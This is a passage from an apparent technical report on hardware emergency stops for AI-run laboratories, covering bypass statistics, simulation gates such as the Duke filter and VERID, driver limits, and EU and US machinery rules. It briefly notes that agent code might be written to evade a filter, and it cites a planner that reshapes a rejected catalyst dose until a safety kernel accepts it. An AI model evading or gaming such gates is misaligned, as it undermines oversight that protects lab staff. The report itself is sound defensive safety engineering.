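| What record is there? | A tag on the heater, and a log entry with the reason, the names and the start and end times |

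The timer alone is not enough, because the original solvent goes from 80 °C to boiling in one minute at full power. Any useful bypass would last long enough for a fire to start.

If only one key exists, it can prevent the agent from controlling the heater while the bypass is on. The key operates both the bypass switch and the switch that gives the agent control, and a person can remove it from either switch only by turning that switch off.

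The fraction of time the stop spends in bypass adds directly to its probability of failure on demand (PFD), if demands are as likely then as at any other time. Bypassing the stop for 8 hours a month disables it for 1.1% of the year. Adding the 0.0088 from hidden faults gives a PFD of 0.0198, just under the permitted 0.02. If someone forgets a bypass for a week, that year's PFD is 0.028 even with no other bypasses.

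### How often people defeat guards

Surveys of industrial machinery suggest that unauthorised bypasses are common. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) describes a study by HVBG, a federation of German accident insurers, in which 940 people, mainly safety experts, filled in a short questionnaire. The experts estimated that 14% of protective devices in metalworking companies had been permanently defeated and another 23% temporarily. The researchers also examined 202 actual cases. Operators rated the added danger lower than inspectors did, and some machines had modes that nobody could use without defeating a guard.

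*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a newer survey by Germany's statutory accident insurance organisation (DGUV), covers 839 respondents from 2020 to 2022. On average, respondents estimated that people defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and for particular tasks on 17.2%. The estimated total for the chemical industry was 22.4%. About a quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard.

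Most respondents (57%) believed the practice had become rarer over the previous ten years, but the surveys show no clear fall. The 2006 figure for metalworking was 37% of devices, and the newer figure for wood and metalworking is 39.6% of machines, though the two are not quite comparable.

All these figures are estimates by people who chose to answer rather than inspectors' counts, and none is specific to laboratories. Smaller studies also suggest that bypassing is common. In HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, managers and operators of computer-controlled machine tools described defeating interlocks as the norm, though HSE cautions that the sample was small. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) found bypassed safeguards in 20 of 37 activities at four plants in Quebec. The plants chose which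 activities to assess, often ones where they already suspected a problem, so the share across all their work is probably lower.

Even a much lower rate of bypassing would cause more failures than faults in the electronics. If people had permanently defeated 10% of laboratory stops, as respondents estimated for machines, a stop picked at random would have a probability of failure on demand of at least 0.1, compared with 0.0088 from hidden faults. A second channel would not help if the same person bypassed both.

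### Why they do it

The DGUV respondents most often named troubleshooting (63%), set-up and adjustment (52%) and repair (51%) as the tasks for which people defeat safeguards. These tasks often require someone to watch a machine move, or to run it with a door open. In a self-driving laboratory, the agent does the routine work and people touch the equipment mainly when something has gone wrong. They may therefore spend a larger share of their time at the bench on the tasks where people are most tempted to defeat safeguards.

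The best answer is to provide a safe way to do those tasks. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool* suggests control modes in which, for example, the machine runs at a quarter of full speed or moves only while someone holds a button down. On the reactor, a troubleshooting mode could disconnect the agent and the dosing pump and limit the heater to 100 W, while keeping the limit interlock active.

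In companies where managers tolerated defeating safeguards, respondents estimated that it happened on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and twice as many respondents reported an accident. This is only a correlation, and badly designed machines might lead managers to tolerate the practice as much as tolerance leads people to defeat guards. The estimate was also higher in companies with fewer than 50 employees (37.1%) than in large ones (23.1%), which is a little worrying because many research groups are that small.

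About a fifth of DGUV's respondents had seen suppliers' staff defeat safeguards, mostly during installation and first tests. Some machines arrived with a substitute actuator, a loose part that makes a door switch register an open door as closed. A laboratory should therefore run the full proof test after the supplier's technician leaves, even if the technician has just demonstrated the stop.

Spurious trips give people another reason to bypass a stop. Ye warns that frequent spurious trips undermine operators' trust and may lead them to bypass the stop temporarily or permanently. Ebrahim and Fisher, in *Visual Aid to Reduce Spurious Trips and Nuisance Alarms*, describe plants with so many alarms and trips that nobody can run them without bypassing a large number of interlocks. Many of these bypasses stay on longer than necessary, or permanently. The Quebec article lists unreliable guards among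 the most frequent reasons for bypassing in the literature. None of these sources measures how many spurious trips people will tolerate, but the explanation is plausible, and reducing spurious trips is useful anyway.

When heartbeats are lost in bursts, a 3.5-second timeout on the reactor's watchdog would cause about 11 spurious trips a day, and someone would probably wire around the watchdog within a week. A 15.5-second timeout would cause about one a year, so the watchdog is far more likely to be connected when the controller freezes.

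## What AI-directed laboratories have installed

Laboratories that let AI agents run instruments have published a lot about their software checks but very little about their safety circuits. Many accounts call both "safety", so it helps to sort the accounts by what would stop the equipment after a bad command. That may be the agent itself, a software gate, a limit in the device's driver, a separate circuit, or the lack of any connection between the agent and the device.

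When an account doesn't mention a hardware stop, that is only weak evidence that the laboratory has none. Commercial instruments often contain interlocks that a research paper has no reason to describe, such as the lock on a centrifuge lid. But nobody outside the laboratory can judge or copy protection that the account doesn't describe.

### Relying on the agent

Anthropic shared the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), its specification for connecting agents to instruments, with a handful of laboratories and manufacturers before announcing it in August 2026. One early user, Zihao Song at the University of Washington, built a system in which an agent supervises qPCR, a method that copies a DNA sequence through repeated heating and cooling. According to Anthropic, the agent watches the amplification curves and stops the run at the right moment.

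This is a reasonable job for an agent, because a late halt probably spoils only a sample. But an agent would be a poor defence against a fault in the heating block, because it could misread the signal or lose its connection and fail to halt the experiment. The microscope agents described earlier show how uneven an agent's judgement can be.

The problem with a person's judgement is speed. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* covers a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, on making a protein more cheaply. When the team offered OpenAI's GPT-5 some new reagents, it tried to include as many as it could. In two months the collaboration tested more than 36,000 reaction compositions and cut the cost by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark. That is roughly 600 compositions a day, so a reviewer working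 eight hours a day would have 48 seconds for each. Although these figures measure only productivity, they suggest that any safe limits in such a laboratory have to work without someone reading every recipe.

### Software that tries a command first

In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a software gate they built for a trapped-ion experiment at Duke University, in which electric fields hold charged particles in a vacuum while lasers cool and probe them. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 writes the control programs, and the gate runs them in a simulator before any of the code reaches an instrument. The "hardware" in the title refers to what the gate protects.

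Each program goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends the program to the filter, the only part of the control system that it can contact.
2. The filter screens the code for forbidden kinds of command, then runs it on a separate computer where software models stand in for the instruments.
3. The simulator lists every operation the program would perform, such as setting a voltage or firing a pulse.
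4. The filter compares each operation with the limits that the operators have set for that device.
5. If every value is within its limits, the filter issues a token that works once, for that exact program, and passes the program on.

If the simulator is unreachable, the filter blocks the program and refers it to a person. A person must also authorise sensitive actions, such as turning off the field that holds the ions, and all use of instruments that the simulator doesn't model. One authorisation can cover several repeats.

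Simulating a run catches more than checking each command separately. Suppose a script for the example reactor starts at 80 °C and repeats "raise the target by 2 kelvin" 20 times. Each command looks harmless, but together they raise the target to 120 °C. In the team's tests, the filter rejected programs whose values exceeded a limit only after many loops.

The filter also approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts that the team submitted. This matters because people are likely to work around a filter that often blocks good experiments, much as they bypass an interlock with too many spurious trips. Working through the filter, and with a little advice from the operators, the agent built a five-stage calibration that cooled the ions close to their lowest energy.

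*Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from QLab, the University of Maryland's quantum laboratory, describes the system as deployed on live experiments at both Duke and Maryland. But the Maryland test used live control hardware without signals from ions, so it shows that the software works at a second site, not that an agent has run a second experiment. The filter cannot ensure that limits are set correctly, that experiments make sense, or that code is not written to evade it.

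The agent on the Duke system is barred altogether from using one device, the oxygen doser. This valve lets a controlled flow of gas into the vacuum chamber, where it reacts with a trapped calcium ion to form a molecule. The valve and its high-voltage line share a control system with the other devices, so the agent could write a command for them. The operators have marked both as denied, and any script that operates them fails the review.

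That rule protects the doser from the agent but not from a valve that sticks open. It also depends on the filter working. A key switch in the doser's power supply would enforce the same rule without software, if the valve closes when it loses voltage. People could leave the switch off except when they need to make new molecules.

#### What the simulator does not know

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a similar gate at Google for liquid-handling robots. VERID keeps a running model of the bench, including the volume in each well and the position of each plate. Every block of commands must pass a simulation against that model before the robot moves.

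In one experiment, the agent tried to lower all eight channels of a pipetting head into a trough. The simulator rejected the move because the channels needed 72.0 mm and the trough was only 71.2 mm long. The agent changed its plan to use seven channels, which fitted. Few people would have noticed the 0.8 mm difference by reading the code.

The gate missed a different problem in an earlier experiment. The agent was diluting dyes, and each step should have carried forward half the dye. The pipette tips were drawing from the bottom of the wells, where the dye had settled, so each transfer carried forward about 70%. Some tips also pressed against the floor and were partly blocked. The simulator tracked volumes and positions, but not layers of dye or tips misplaced by a fraction of a millimetre. A person found the cause by watching the video.

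The tests used food colouring and water, so the mistake only wasted time. With a hazardous reagent, a blocked tip could leave the model showing a dose that never reached the vessel.

*Safe-SDL* describes a more dangerous case. An AI planner commands that a reactor's whole dose of catalyst be added at once. A simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, and the safety kernel rejects the command. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which the kernel accepts. *Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but does not name the reaction, the laboratory or the date, so it is better treated as an illustration than as a test result.

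Adding a chemical slowly helps only if it reacts about as fast as it arrives, and the simulator has to know that speed. Take the example reactor and the reaction that releases 75 kJ in total, and 50 W at 80 °C when all the reagent is present. If the speed is proportional to the amount of reagent left, the share still unreacted at the end of dosing is

(τ ÷ t) · (1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where t is the dosing time and τ is 75,000 J ÷ 50 W = 1,500 seconds. With t at 1,800 seconds (30 minutes), about 58% of the reagent has not yet reacted when the pump stops. If the cooling then fails, the remaining 44 kJ can take the liquid from 80 °C to 124 °C, well past the original solvent's boiling point.

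A simulator that assumed a reaction ten times faster would predict only 8% remaining and a temperature rise of about 6 kelvin, so the plan would pass the gate. The reactor would still need its backup cooling, even though the gate had worked as designed.

### Limits that a person approves

Before a campaign at the Toronto chromatography laboratory described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, a researcher approves a plan that sets the measurement method, the number of injections and the wells that the agent may use. The researcher separately switches on the agent's permission to act. Software then checks each request against the plan. It refused requests 12 times in the first 52 minutes, at least once because the agent tried to submit an injection before it had permission.

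About 20 minutes after approving the plan, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so someone wrote the new number directly into the campaign's record, outside the approval process.

The change was harmless in itself, since it allowed only ten more injections. But it resembles the bypass at the Dutch refinery, where operators used old switches because the official timers did not suit them. If a laboratory stored a temperature ceiling in the same kind of record, someone in a hurry could raise it the same way. By contrast, changing the limiter on the example reactor requires going to the bench with a screwdriver.

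In the Toronto work on chemical synthesis, the agent proposed which reactions to test, and chemists reviewed its design. The only instrument the agent ran was the one that analysed the products. Each well held only 0.2 ml, with about 2 micromoles of the starting material. Even if the reaction released 500 kJ per mole, which is a high estimate, the total would be 1 J, enough to warm the well by a kelvin or two. The laboratory keeps the instrument's safety interlocks under its own control, which is probably enough for this experiment, but the same software running a half-litre reactor would need much more protection.

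### Limits in the driver

A limit in the driver acts closer to the equipment than approval of a plan does. MHS relies on such limits, and Anthropic describes the MHS driver as software.

QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the same standard, MHS, enforces each device's declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. QuEra builds quantum computers that control atoms with lasers, and it tried MHS on test equipment worth about $0.7 million.

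A driver limit is independent of the model but still depends on software, so it gives weaker protection than a limit that needs no software. It disappears if the computer running the driver freezes. QuEra may also have circuits that work on their own and only report to the driver, but it describes none, so a reader cannot tell whether the emergency stop would work with the computer switched off.

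QuEra's published results concern laser control. The laser must stay locked to an exact frequency, and a vibration or a blocked beam can break the lock. Claude developed a program that diagnoses the problem and restores the lock. The program succeeded in 695 of 700 trials, with 100 trials for each of seven kinds of disturbance. It took between 1 and 14 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for an expert. It also recovered all 43 times that the laser spontaneously jumped to a wrong frequency.

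In 700 trials, the program never reported success at the wrong frequency, so the laboratory can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below about 1 in 230 under the same conditions. This may be the most useful result for safety, because an agent that acts on false reports of success can do a lot of damage.

None of this tests the interlocks, because none of the disturbances that QuEra describes requires an interlock to trip. Even 700 successful trips in a row would provide little evidence about the probability of failure on demand (PFD), because hidden faults usually develop over months or years, and a circuit that trips in the morning will almost certainly trip again in the afternoon.

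QuEra uses a fixed script to restore the lock. People can inspect the script, and it runs without the AI, so its behaviour does not change when the laboratory switches to a new model.

The AI still takes part in a separate tuning process, which evaluated about 12,500 settings for the lock and reversed every one that dropped it. This approach works well when a mistake wastes a few seconds of laser time. It would not work for the reactor's heater, because the hot plate keeps warming the liquid after the power is off. QuEra also says that the lock can recover with no one in the building, in which case nobody is there to press an emergency stop.

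A team at Carnegie Mellon University used MHS to run dose-response experiments about three times faster than before. An agent directed a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras through three computers with incompatible interfaces. In a reported test, the team induced six faults, including an active emergency stop, and the system blocked every command before anything moved. Anthropic's announcement does not mention this test, so the result needs confirmation.

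If the result is right, the software refuses to start a movement once someone has pressed the emergency stop. That is useful because an agent that retries might otherwise move the arm again. But the result does not show that pressing the button halts an arm that is already moving. To test that, someone would have to press it during a movement and measure how far the arm travels afterwards.

### What PUDA built and *Safe-SDL* proposed

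Ren and colleagues report deploying their laboratory software, PUDA, for sample handling, materials synthesis and device measurements. *Safe-SDL* is a proposal, and its first version leaves results from real deployments to later versions.

In PUDA, the agent can act only through driver commands that engineers have reviewed, which keeps the review manageable. For the example reactor, an engineer would check a handful of commands, such as "heat" and "dose", against the questions in the hazard table. PUDA can also work with steps that require a person's approval before the agent applies a voltage or heats a reactor.

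Ren and colleagues leave device-specific protection to the driver, the interlocks, the laboratory's procedures and human review, and they do not claim that PUDA makes every possible command safe. A laboratory that installs PUDA on hazardous equipment still has to build its own hardware stop.

PUDA's agent can reset a device if the device's driver offers a reviewed reset command, so no driver should offer the safety relay's reset as one of these commands. PUDA's messaging system can also store commands and replay them later. A "heat" command that was waiting when the stop tripped might then run after someone presses the reset button, unless the command has an expiry time.

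*Safe-SDL* covers far more, proposing a fixed sequence for every operation. The AI requests a change, the software locks the equipment needed, a simulation runs, and a validator checks the result before the hardware acts. Sensors then confirm the outcome. The barrier functions described earlier, running on dedicated hardware, come closest to a hardware stop, but *Safe-SDL* reports no laboratory that has built that layer.

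*Safe-SDL* points to existing systems that use some of its ideas. The main chemical one is UniLabOS, an operating system for laboratories. UniLabOS checks a planned operation against its rules and the available materials, acts, and then uses sensors to confirm the change. *Safe-SDL* describes no separate circuit to back up these checks. It also lists overheated reactions and robot collisions among incidents in self-driving laboratories, but it gives no laboratory or date for them, so readers cannot use them to estimate a demand rate.

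*Safe-SDL* would let a system work with less supervision after it has run without incident, typically for hundreds of operations. That is a short record for hazardous equipment. After 300 operations without an incident, a laboratory can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1 in 100 will go wrong. At one operation an hour for 8,000 hours a year, that still allows up to 80 incidents a year. Hundreds of operations might be enough to trust an agent with pipetting, but they provide very little evidence that solvent fires will be as rare as the once in a thousand years that a laboratory can tolerate.

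PUDA is therefore the better model for a laboratory that wants working software now, while *Safe-SDL* has the more useful list of protections to consider. Neither provides a tested design for a circuit that cuts power.

### Separate controllers and circuits

In the sputtering system of Penkov and colleagues, the agent cannot command the controller that runs the vacuum. A bad recipe could ruin a mirror, but the agent could not use that controller to let air into the chamber. This separation does not make the vacuum controller a safety controller with a known PFD.

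Particle accelerators are unusual because their interlocks are much older than their AI agents. The safety systems at SLAC, DESY and the Large Hadron Collider, described earlier, protect people whether a human or an agent is operating the machine, so a facility can add an agent without changing such a system.

Osprey is a framework for using agents in settings such as accelerator control rooms. *Safe-SDL* describes Osprey's approach as "Plan-First", in which the agent must present a complete plan and a person must approve it before any hardware responds. The plan lists the order of the steps, the required resources and a safety assessment.

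At an accelerator, a human operator can reject a plan that is pointless or likely to damage the machine. The personnel interlocks keep the beam off while someone is in the tunnel, even if a tired operator has approved the plan, but they don't screen out bad plans. A chemistry laboratory that copies only the approval step leaves out the stronger safeguard.

Some experiments are too fast for an interlock or a watchdog to stop. *Safe-SDL* discusses flash Joule heating, which uses a burst of current to heat a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. If a contactor takes a tenth of a second to open, the burst ends first. The practical protection is to limit the energy available for each burst so that even the largest does no harm.

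### Equipment with no connection to the agent

The Duke system also has an oven that supplies atoms to the trap. A bench power supply heats the oven, and people control that supply through a separate cable, outside the system that runs the experiment. The oven never appears in a simulation, and the agent has no interface to it, so no command the agent writes for the experiment can turn on the oven, even if the filter fails.

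This works well for equipment that the agent rarely needs, but it does not protect the oven from its own faults. A power supply stuck at full output would overheat the oven with or without an agent, so the oven may still need a limit interlock.

The separation also ends once someone connects the oven. At Duke, the operators can add an instrument by giving the agent a set of tools for it and listing them in the filter. Such connections are likely to become more common in industry. MHS does not yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface, but Anthropic is working with manufacturers to add drivers to such devices. A laboratory that counts an old furnace's lack of an interface as a safeguard should put that in writing and label the furnace, because a colleague may otherwise connect it during the next upgrade.

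### The published cases compared

Few of these accounts give enough detail to apply the independence checklist. An operator could resolve much of the doubt about equipment with an emergency stop by switching off the agent's computer and the driver's computer during a harmless run, then pressing the button to see whether the equipment halts. In the table, "not stated" means that the account doesn't mention the protection, which may still exist.

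| System | Status | What stops a bad command | Protection outside the agent's software | Published test of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qPCR at the University of Washington | Built | The agent halts the run | Not stated | Not stated |
| Trapped ions at Duke, by Wang and colleagues | Built | A simulation gate and human approval | No interface to the oven; separate circuit not stated | 631 legitimate scripts approved; 1,932 scripts used to probe the filter |
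| VERID, by Delley and colleagues | Built | A simulation gate | None mentioned in its discussion of operational safety | Rejected a pipetting move that would have hit a trough |
| Chromatography in Toronto | Built | Software checks against an approved plan | Interlocks under the laboratory's control | 12 automatic refusals early in a real campaign |
| Laser equipment at QuEra | Built | Limits at the hardware interface | Interlocks and emergency stops named; circuits not stated | Not stated; the 700 trials tested control |
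| Dose-response experiments at Carnegie Mellon | Built | Limits in the MHS driver | Not stated | Six induced faults, reportedly all blocked |
| PUDA, by Ren and colleagues | Built and in use | Reviewed driver commands and value checks | Left to each laboratory | Not stated |
| Sputtering system of Penkov and colleagues | Built | Access levels and software interlocks | A vacuum controller that the workstation cannot command | Not tested against attack |
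| Osprey, as described in *Safe-SDL* | Existing framework | A person approves the plan | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Safe-SDL* | Proposal | Simulation and a safety kernel | Barrier functions on dedicated hardware, with no build reported | An example that names no reaction or date |

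## Standards and laws that apply

Standards for hardware stops are voluntary unless a law, contract or insurer makes them binding. They are still the best basis for judging a stop because they record what engineers have learned from many failures. Most were written for factories, so a laboratory has to choose the right standard for each part of its installation.

### Which standard to use

| Document | What to use it for | What it requires of a stop | Written for |
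|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Safety relays, safety PLCs and other bought parts | A SIL supported by failure rates, self-checks and a controlled design process | Makers of safety electronics in any industry |
| IEC 61511 | Stops on a chemical process, such as the reactor's over-temperature interlock | A written specification, separation from normal control, a reliability calculation, proof tests and control of bypasses | Chemical plants and refineries |
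| ISO 13849-1 | Stops that protect people from moving machinery | A performance level from a (lowest) to e | Factory machinery |
| IEC 61010-1 and its special parts | Bought instruments | Protection that still works after any single fault | Makers of laboratory, test and control equipment |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Robot arms (part 1) and complete robot cells (part 2) | Stops, guards and speed limits with stated reliability | Industrial robots |

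IEC 61511 fits the example reactor best. The reactor's specification would record the safe state, the 103 °C trip point, the process safety time, the test interval and how to reset the stop, and might fill two pages. The rest of the standard is written for organizations with an engineering department that can supply audits and independent assessors. A small research group can use the method without these, but it should not then claim to comply with the standard.

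ISO 13849-1 rates a stop by its dangerous failures per hour and assumes frequent demands, which suits a door switch that people use many times a day. The earlier worst-case target for the reactor, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, would fall in performance level c. The level a machine needs depends on how badly it could injure someone, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. An arm is harder to avoid if an agent can start it at any moment than if a colleague starts it by hand.

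IEC 61010 covers each instrument as its maker ships it, with separate sections of the standard for heating equipment, centrifuges and automatic laboratory equipment. A certificate for a hot plate therefore doesn't cover the solvent on it or the script that controls it. For robots, part 2 of ISO 10218 assigns safety duties to whoever assembles the cell, which in a self-driving laboratory is often the laboratory itself. The 2025 edition states reliability requirements that the previous one left largely implicit, and it adds cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety.

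A factory cell usually repeats a task that someone has checked, but an agent may invent a new task every hour. A risk assessment under any of these standards should therefore cover everything the agent can command, as the hazard table for the reactor does.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

In the European Union, some of this becomes law. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It defines machinery roughly as linked parts, at least one of which moves, that have a drive system and are joined for a specific application. A plain hot plate is not machinery, but the example reactor probably is, because it has a powered stirrer and a dosing pump. Several machines under common control that work as one also count as machinery, and many self-driving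 laboratories fit this description.

Under the regulation, anyone who builds machinery and puts it into service for their own use is a manufacturer. A university that assembles its own robot cell would therefore have to assess the risks, write the technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. It would also have to keep the papers for at least ten years.

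Several of the design requirements bear directly on hardware stops:

- The emergency stop must be available in every operating mode. Releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one.
- Losing power or the network connection must not create a hazard, and the machine must not drop anything it is holding.
- Connecting another device, such as an agent's computer, must not create a hazard.
- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings where that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning.
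- In automatic mode, the machine may restart by itself after a stoppage only if this creates no hazard.
- Users must be able to test the safety functions, and protective devices must not be easy to bypass.

The regulation also requires that an emergency stop back up other safeguards, not replace them. It does not require an emergency stop on machines where one would not reduce the risk.

A stop built as the earlier sections describe would do much to meet these requirements. However, the regulation does not require hardware, and it lists software among the things that can perform a safety function. It also does not set a PFD or a SIL. A machine that follows harmonised standards, which are European standards listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover.

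### The exclusion for research machinery

The regulation does not apply to machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". This exempts a rig that a team builds for one research project and then dismantles. A permanent self-driving laboratory is not exempt, because its use is not temporary. Nor is a standard robot arm, even if the project lasts only a month, because it was not specially designed for research.

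The regulation does not define "temporary", so there will be disputes. The European Commission's guide to the old directive, which had almost the same exclusion, limited the exclusion to equipment that goes out of use when its project ends. It did not extend it to machinery permanently installed for general research. The guide is not law, but a laboratory that ignores it would be taking a risk.

The exclusion is difficult to apply to a platform that stays for ten years while the experiments on it change every few weeks. Special fixtures for one experiment might be excluded, but the platform probably is not. A laboratory that relies on the exclusion should write down which project the equipment serves and when that project ends. National workplace safety rules apply either way.

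### Adding an agent to a machine already in use

A laboratory that buys a finished robot can become its legal manufacturer by making a "substantial modification", a physical or digital change that the original maker did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also make it necessary either to add guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or to take new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

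Connecting an agent is a digital change, but it may not meet the rest of the definition. If the robot's manufacturer provides a programming interface for outside software, it has arguably foreseen the connection. But if the agent makes the arm move in ways that call for a light curtain, and the technician has to rewire the robot's safety controller to fit one, the laboratory probably takes on the manufacturer's duties for that robot.

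A separate interlock that cuts the supply without touching the robot's own safety controller might avoid this. No court has confirmed this reading of the text, so a laboratory should ask the machine's maker before relying on it.

### When an outside body must assess a safety component

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an official summary, lists the categories that require third-party assessment. One is safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". The regulation also requires third-party assessment when such a system is built into a machine, but only of that system.

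| Part | Laboratory example | Does an outside body have to assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning | A camera system that learns to recognise hands and stops the arm | Yes, always |
| Logic unit for safety functions | A safety relay module or safety PLC | Only if its maker has not followed harmonised standards, or EU common specifications, that cover all the relevant requirements |
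| Device that detects people | A light curtain | Same as for a logic unit |
| Emergency stop device | A red button | No, its maker assesses it |

These rules apply to the part's manufacturer, so a laboratory that buys a certified safety relay does not need to have it reassessed.

An agent that only chooses experiments performs no safety function, so it is outside the machine-learning category. That could change if the laboratory relied on the agent to halt the arm when someone reached in. Whether the agent counts as "self-evolving" would still be unclear, because the regulation does not define the term. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, although its behaviour can change with its notes, tools and instructions. The simplest way to avoid the question is to give the safety function to a circuit that does not learn.

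The regulation adds requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. If software performs the safety function, it must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and that data must remain available for a year.

### Is a file that limits a robot's speed a safety component?

TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* argues that a Model Hardware Standard file limiting a robot arm's speed and angles performs a safety function, so whoever writes it may have written a regulated safety component. The regulation's definition gives several tests:

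1. **Is it a component?** Digital components count, including software. A file of numbers does nothing until a driver enforces it, so the file and driver together are a more likely candidate than the file alone.
2. **Does it protect people?** A limit that keeps the arm from injuring someone would qualify. One that only protects a lens would not, because a safety component is one whose failure endangers people.
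3. **Does someone supply it separately?** A company that offers the file on its own, even free of charge, may be placing it on the market. A laboratory that writes one for its own arm is not.
4. **Can the machine work without it?** Most arms can move without such a file, so this test is easy to meet.

TNW's claim is therefore right in a fairly narrow case, where a company separately supplies a file and driver meant to protect people. If a robot's maker ships the limits as part of the arm, the limits are not a separate safety component, but the whole arm still has to comply.

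The article also suggests that self-declaration may no longer be enough. Self-declaration would usually be enough for a fixed speed limit, because the limit does not learn. An authority might class the driver as a logic unit, but the driver's maker could still avoid outside assessment by following suitable harmonised standards.

The supplier's intention matters too. If the supplier describes the file as operating advice and not as protection for people, it has a better case that the file is not a safety component. A laboratory should then not count the file as protection.

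### The 2026 amendment

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment signed on 8 July 2026, ended the direct application of the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements to machinery, according to the text on EUR-Lex. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's research exclusion and its start date of 20 January 2027 are unchanged.

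*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes that harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that moving machinery out of the AI Act leaves machinery makers without equivalent AI rules for two years. The Machinery Regulation does lack the AI Act's detailed duties on matters such as data governance, but its outside assessment of learning safety components and its limits on self-evolving machines both start in January 2027. The same amendment also delayed the AI Act's own rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, which is the main reason for the two-year wait. Moving machinery out of the Act adds to that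 wait only if the Commission is late.

The AI Act's definition of a safety component has also changed. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, features that only assist users or improve performance are not automatically high-risk, provided their failure poses no risk to health or safety. This exception might cover an agent that adjusts a microscope's focus, but it is less likely to cover one that controls the example reactor's heater, where a failure can start a fire.

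### The rules in the United States

The main US rule for chemical laboratories is OSHA's laboratory standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450. It covers work with hazardous chemicals in containers that one person can easily and safely handle, if the work is not part of a production process. Employers must have a written chemical hygiene plan that sets out, among other things, how they keep fume hoods and other protective equipment working properly and which activities need prior approval.

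The standard does not set a probability of failure on demand (PFD) or a test interval for interlocks, but a laboratory can set its own in the plan. The plan could list the reactor's stop as protective equipment with a yearly proof test, and require approval before an agent starts any new process that gives off heat.

OSHA's process safety management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, is much closer to IEC 61511. It requires a hazard analysis, written procedures, and inspection and testing of controls, including interlocks. But it applies only above certain quantities. The threshold for flammable liquids with a flash point below about 38 °C is 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg) in one location, and a laboratory would need about 9,000 of the example reactors to reach it. Thresholds for toxic chemicals are lower, for example 1,500 pounds for chlorine and 100 pounds for phosgene, but few laboratories hold even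 that much.

A reactor below the threshold quantity can still injure someone standing beside it. OSHA's general duty clause still requires employers to deal with recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury, whatever the quantity. OSHA's machine-guarding rules can also apply to robot arms.

Under 29 CFR 1910.147, people repairing equipment must also isolate it from its energy sources. Push buttons and other control-circuit devices do not count as isolation, so pressing the emergency stop is not enough before someone works inside a robot. For equipment with a plug, unplugging it is normally sufficient if the person doing the work keeps control of the plug and no other stored energy remains.

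Federal OSHA does not cover employees of state and local governments, including those at many public universities. Some states have their own plans that do, so the rules that apply depend on where the laboratory is.

### Guidance on AI in safety functions

IEC 61508 predates language models, but its software part advises against using AI to correct faults in systems at SIL 2 or above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, discusses AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing one, and ordinary safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. The example reactor uses the last of these arrangements.

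The report sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety. An AI system that decides when to stop the machine is at the most demanding level. A lower level covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the stop has to act. The reactor's agent belongs at this lower level because it cannot alter the limiter but can make it have to act more often.

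TR 5469 is a technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify that a stop complies with it. ISO and IEC have been preparing a fuller successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with parts planned for requirements, guidance and examples.

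## Harms that a hardware stop does not catch

A limit interlock acts only on what it measures. The limiter on the example reactor responds to overheating, even when a working controller causes it by following a wrong instruction, but not to harms that leave the temperature normal.

### Harm while every reading is normal

A dangerous product can form at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Suppose someone cleans the reactor with bleach and leaves some behind, and the agent's next recipe begins by adding an acid. The mixture gives off chlorine, a toxic gas. The temperature limiter reads 22 °C and the watchdog still receives its heartbeats, so neither stops the experiment.

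A chlorine detector wired to the dosing pump would catch a chlorine release if somebody thought to install it beforehand, but nobody can install a detector for a substance that does not exist yet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how a drug-discovery model, repurposed to look for toxic molecules, listed tens of thousands of candidates within hours, some of them new.

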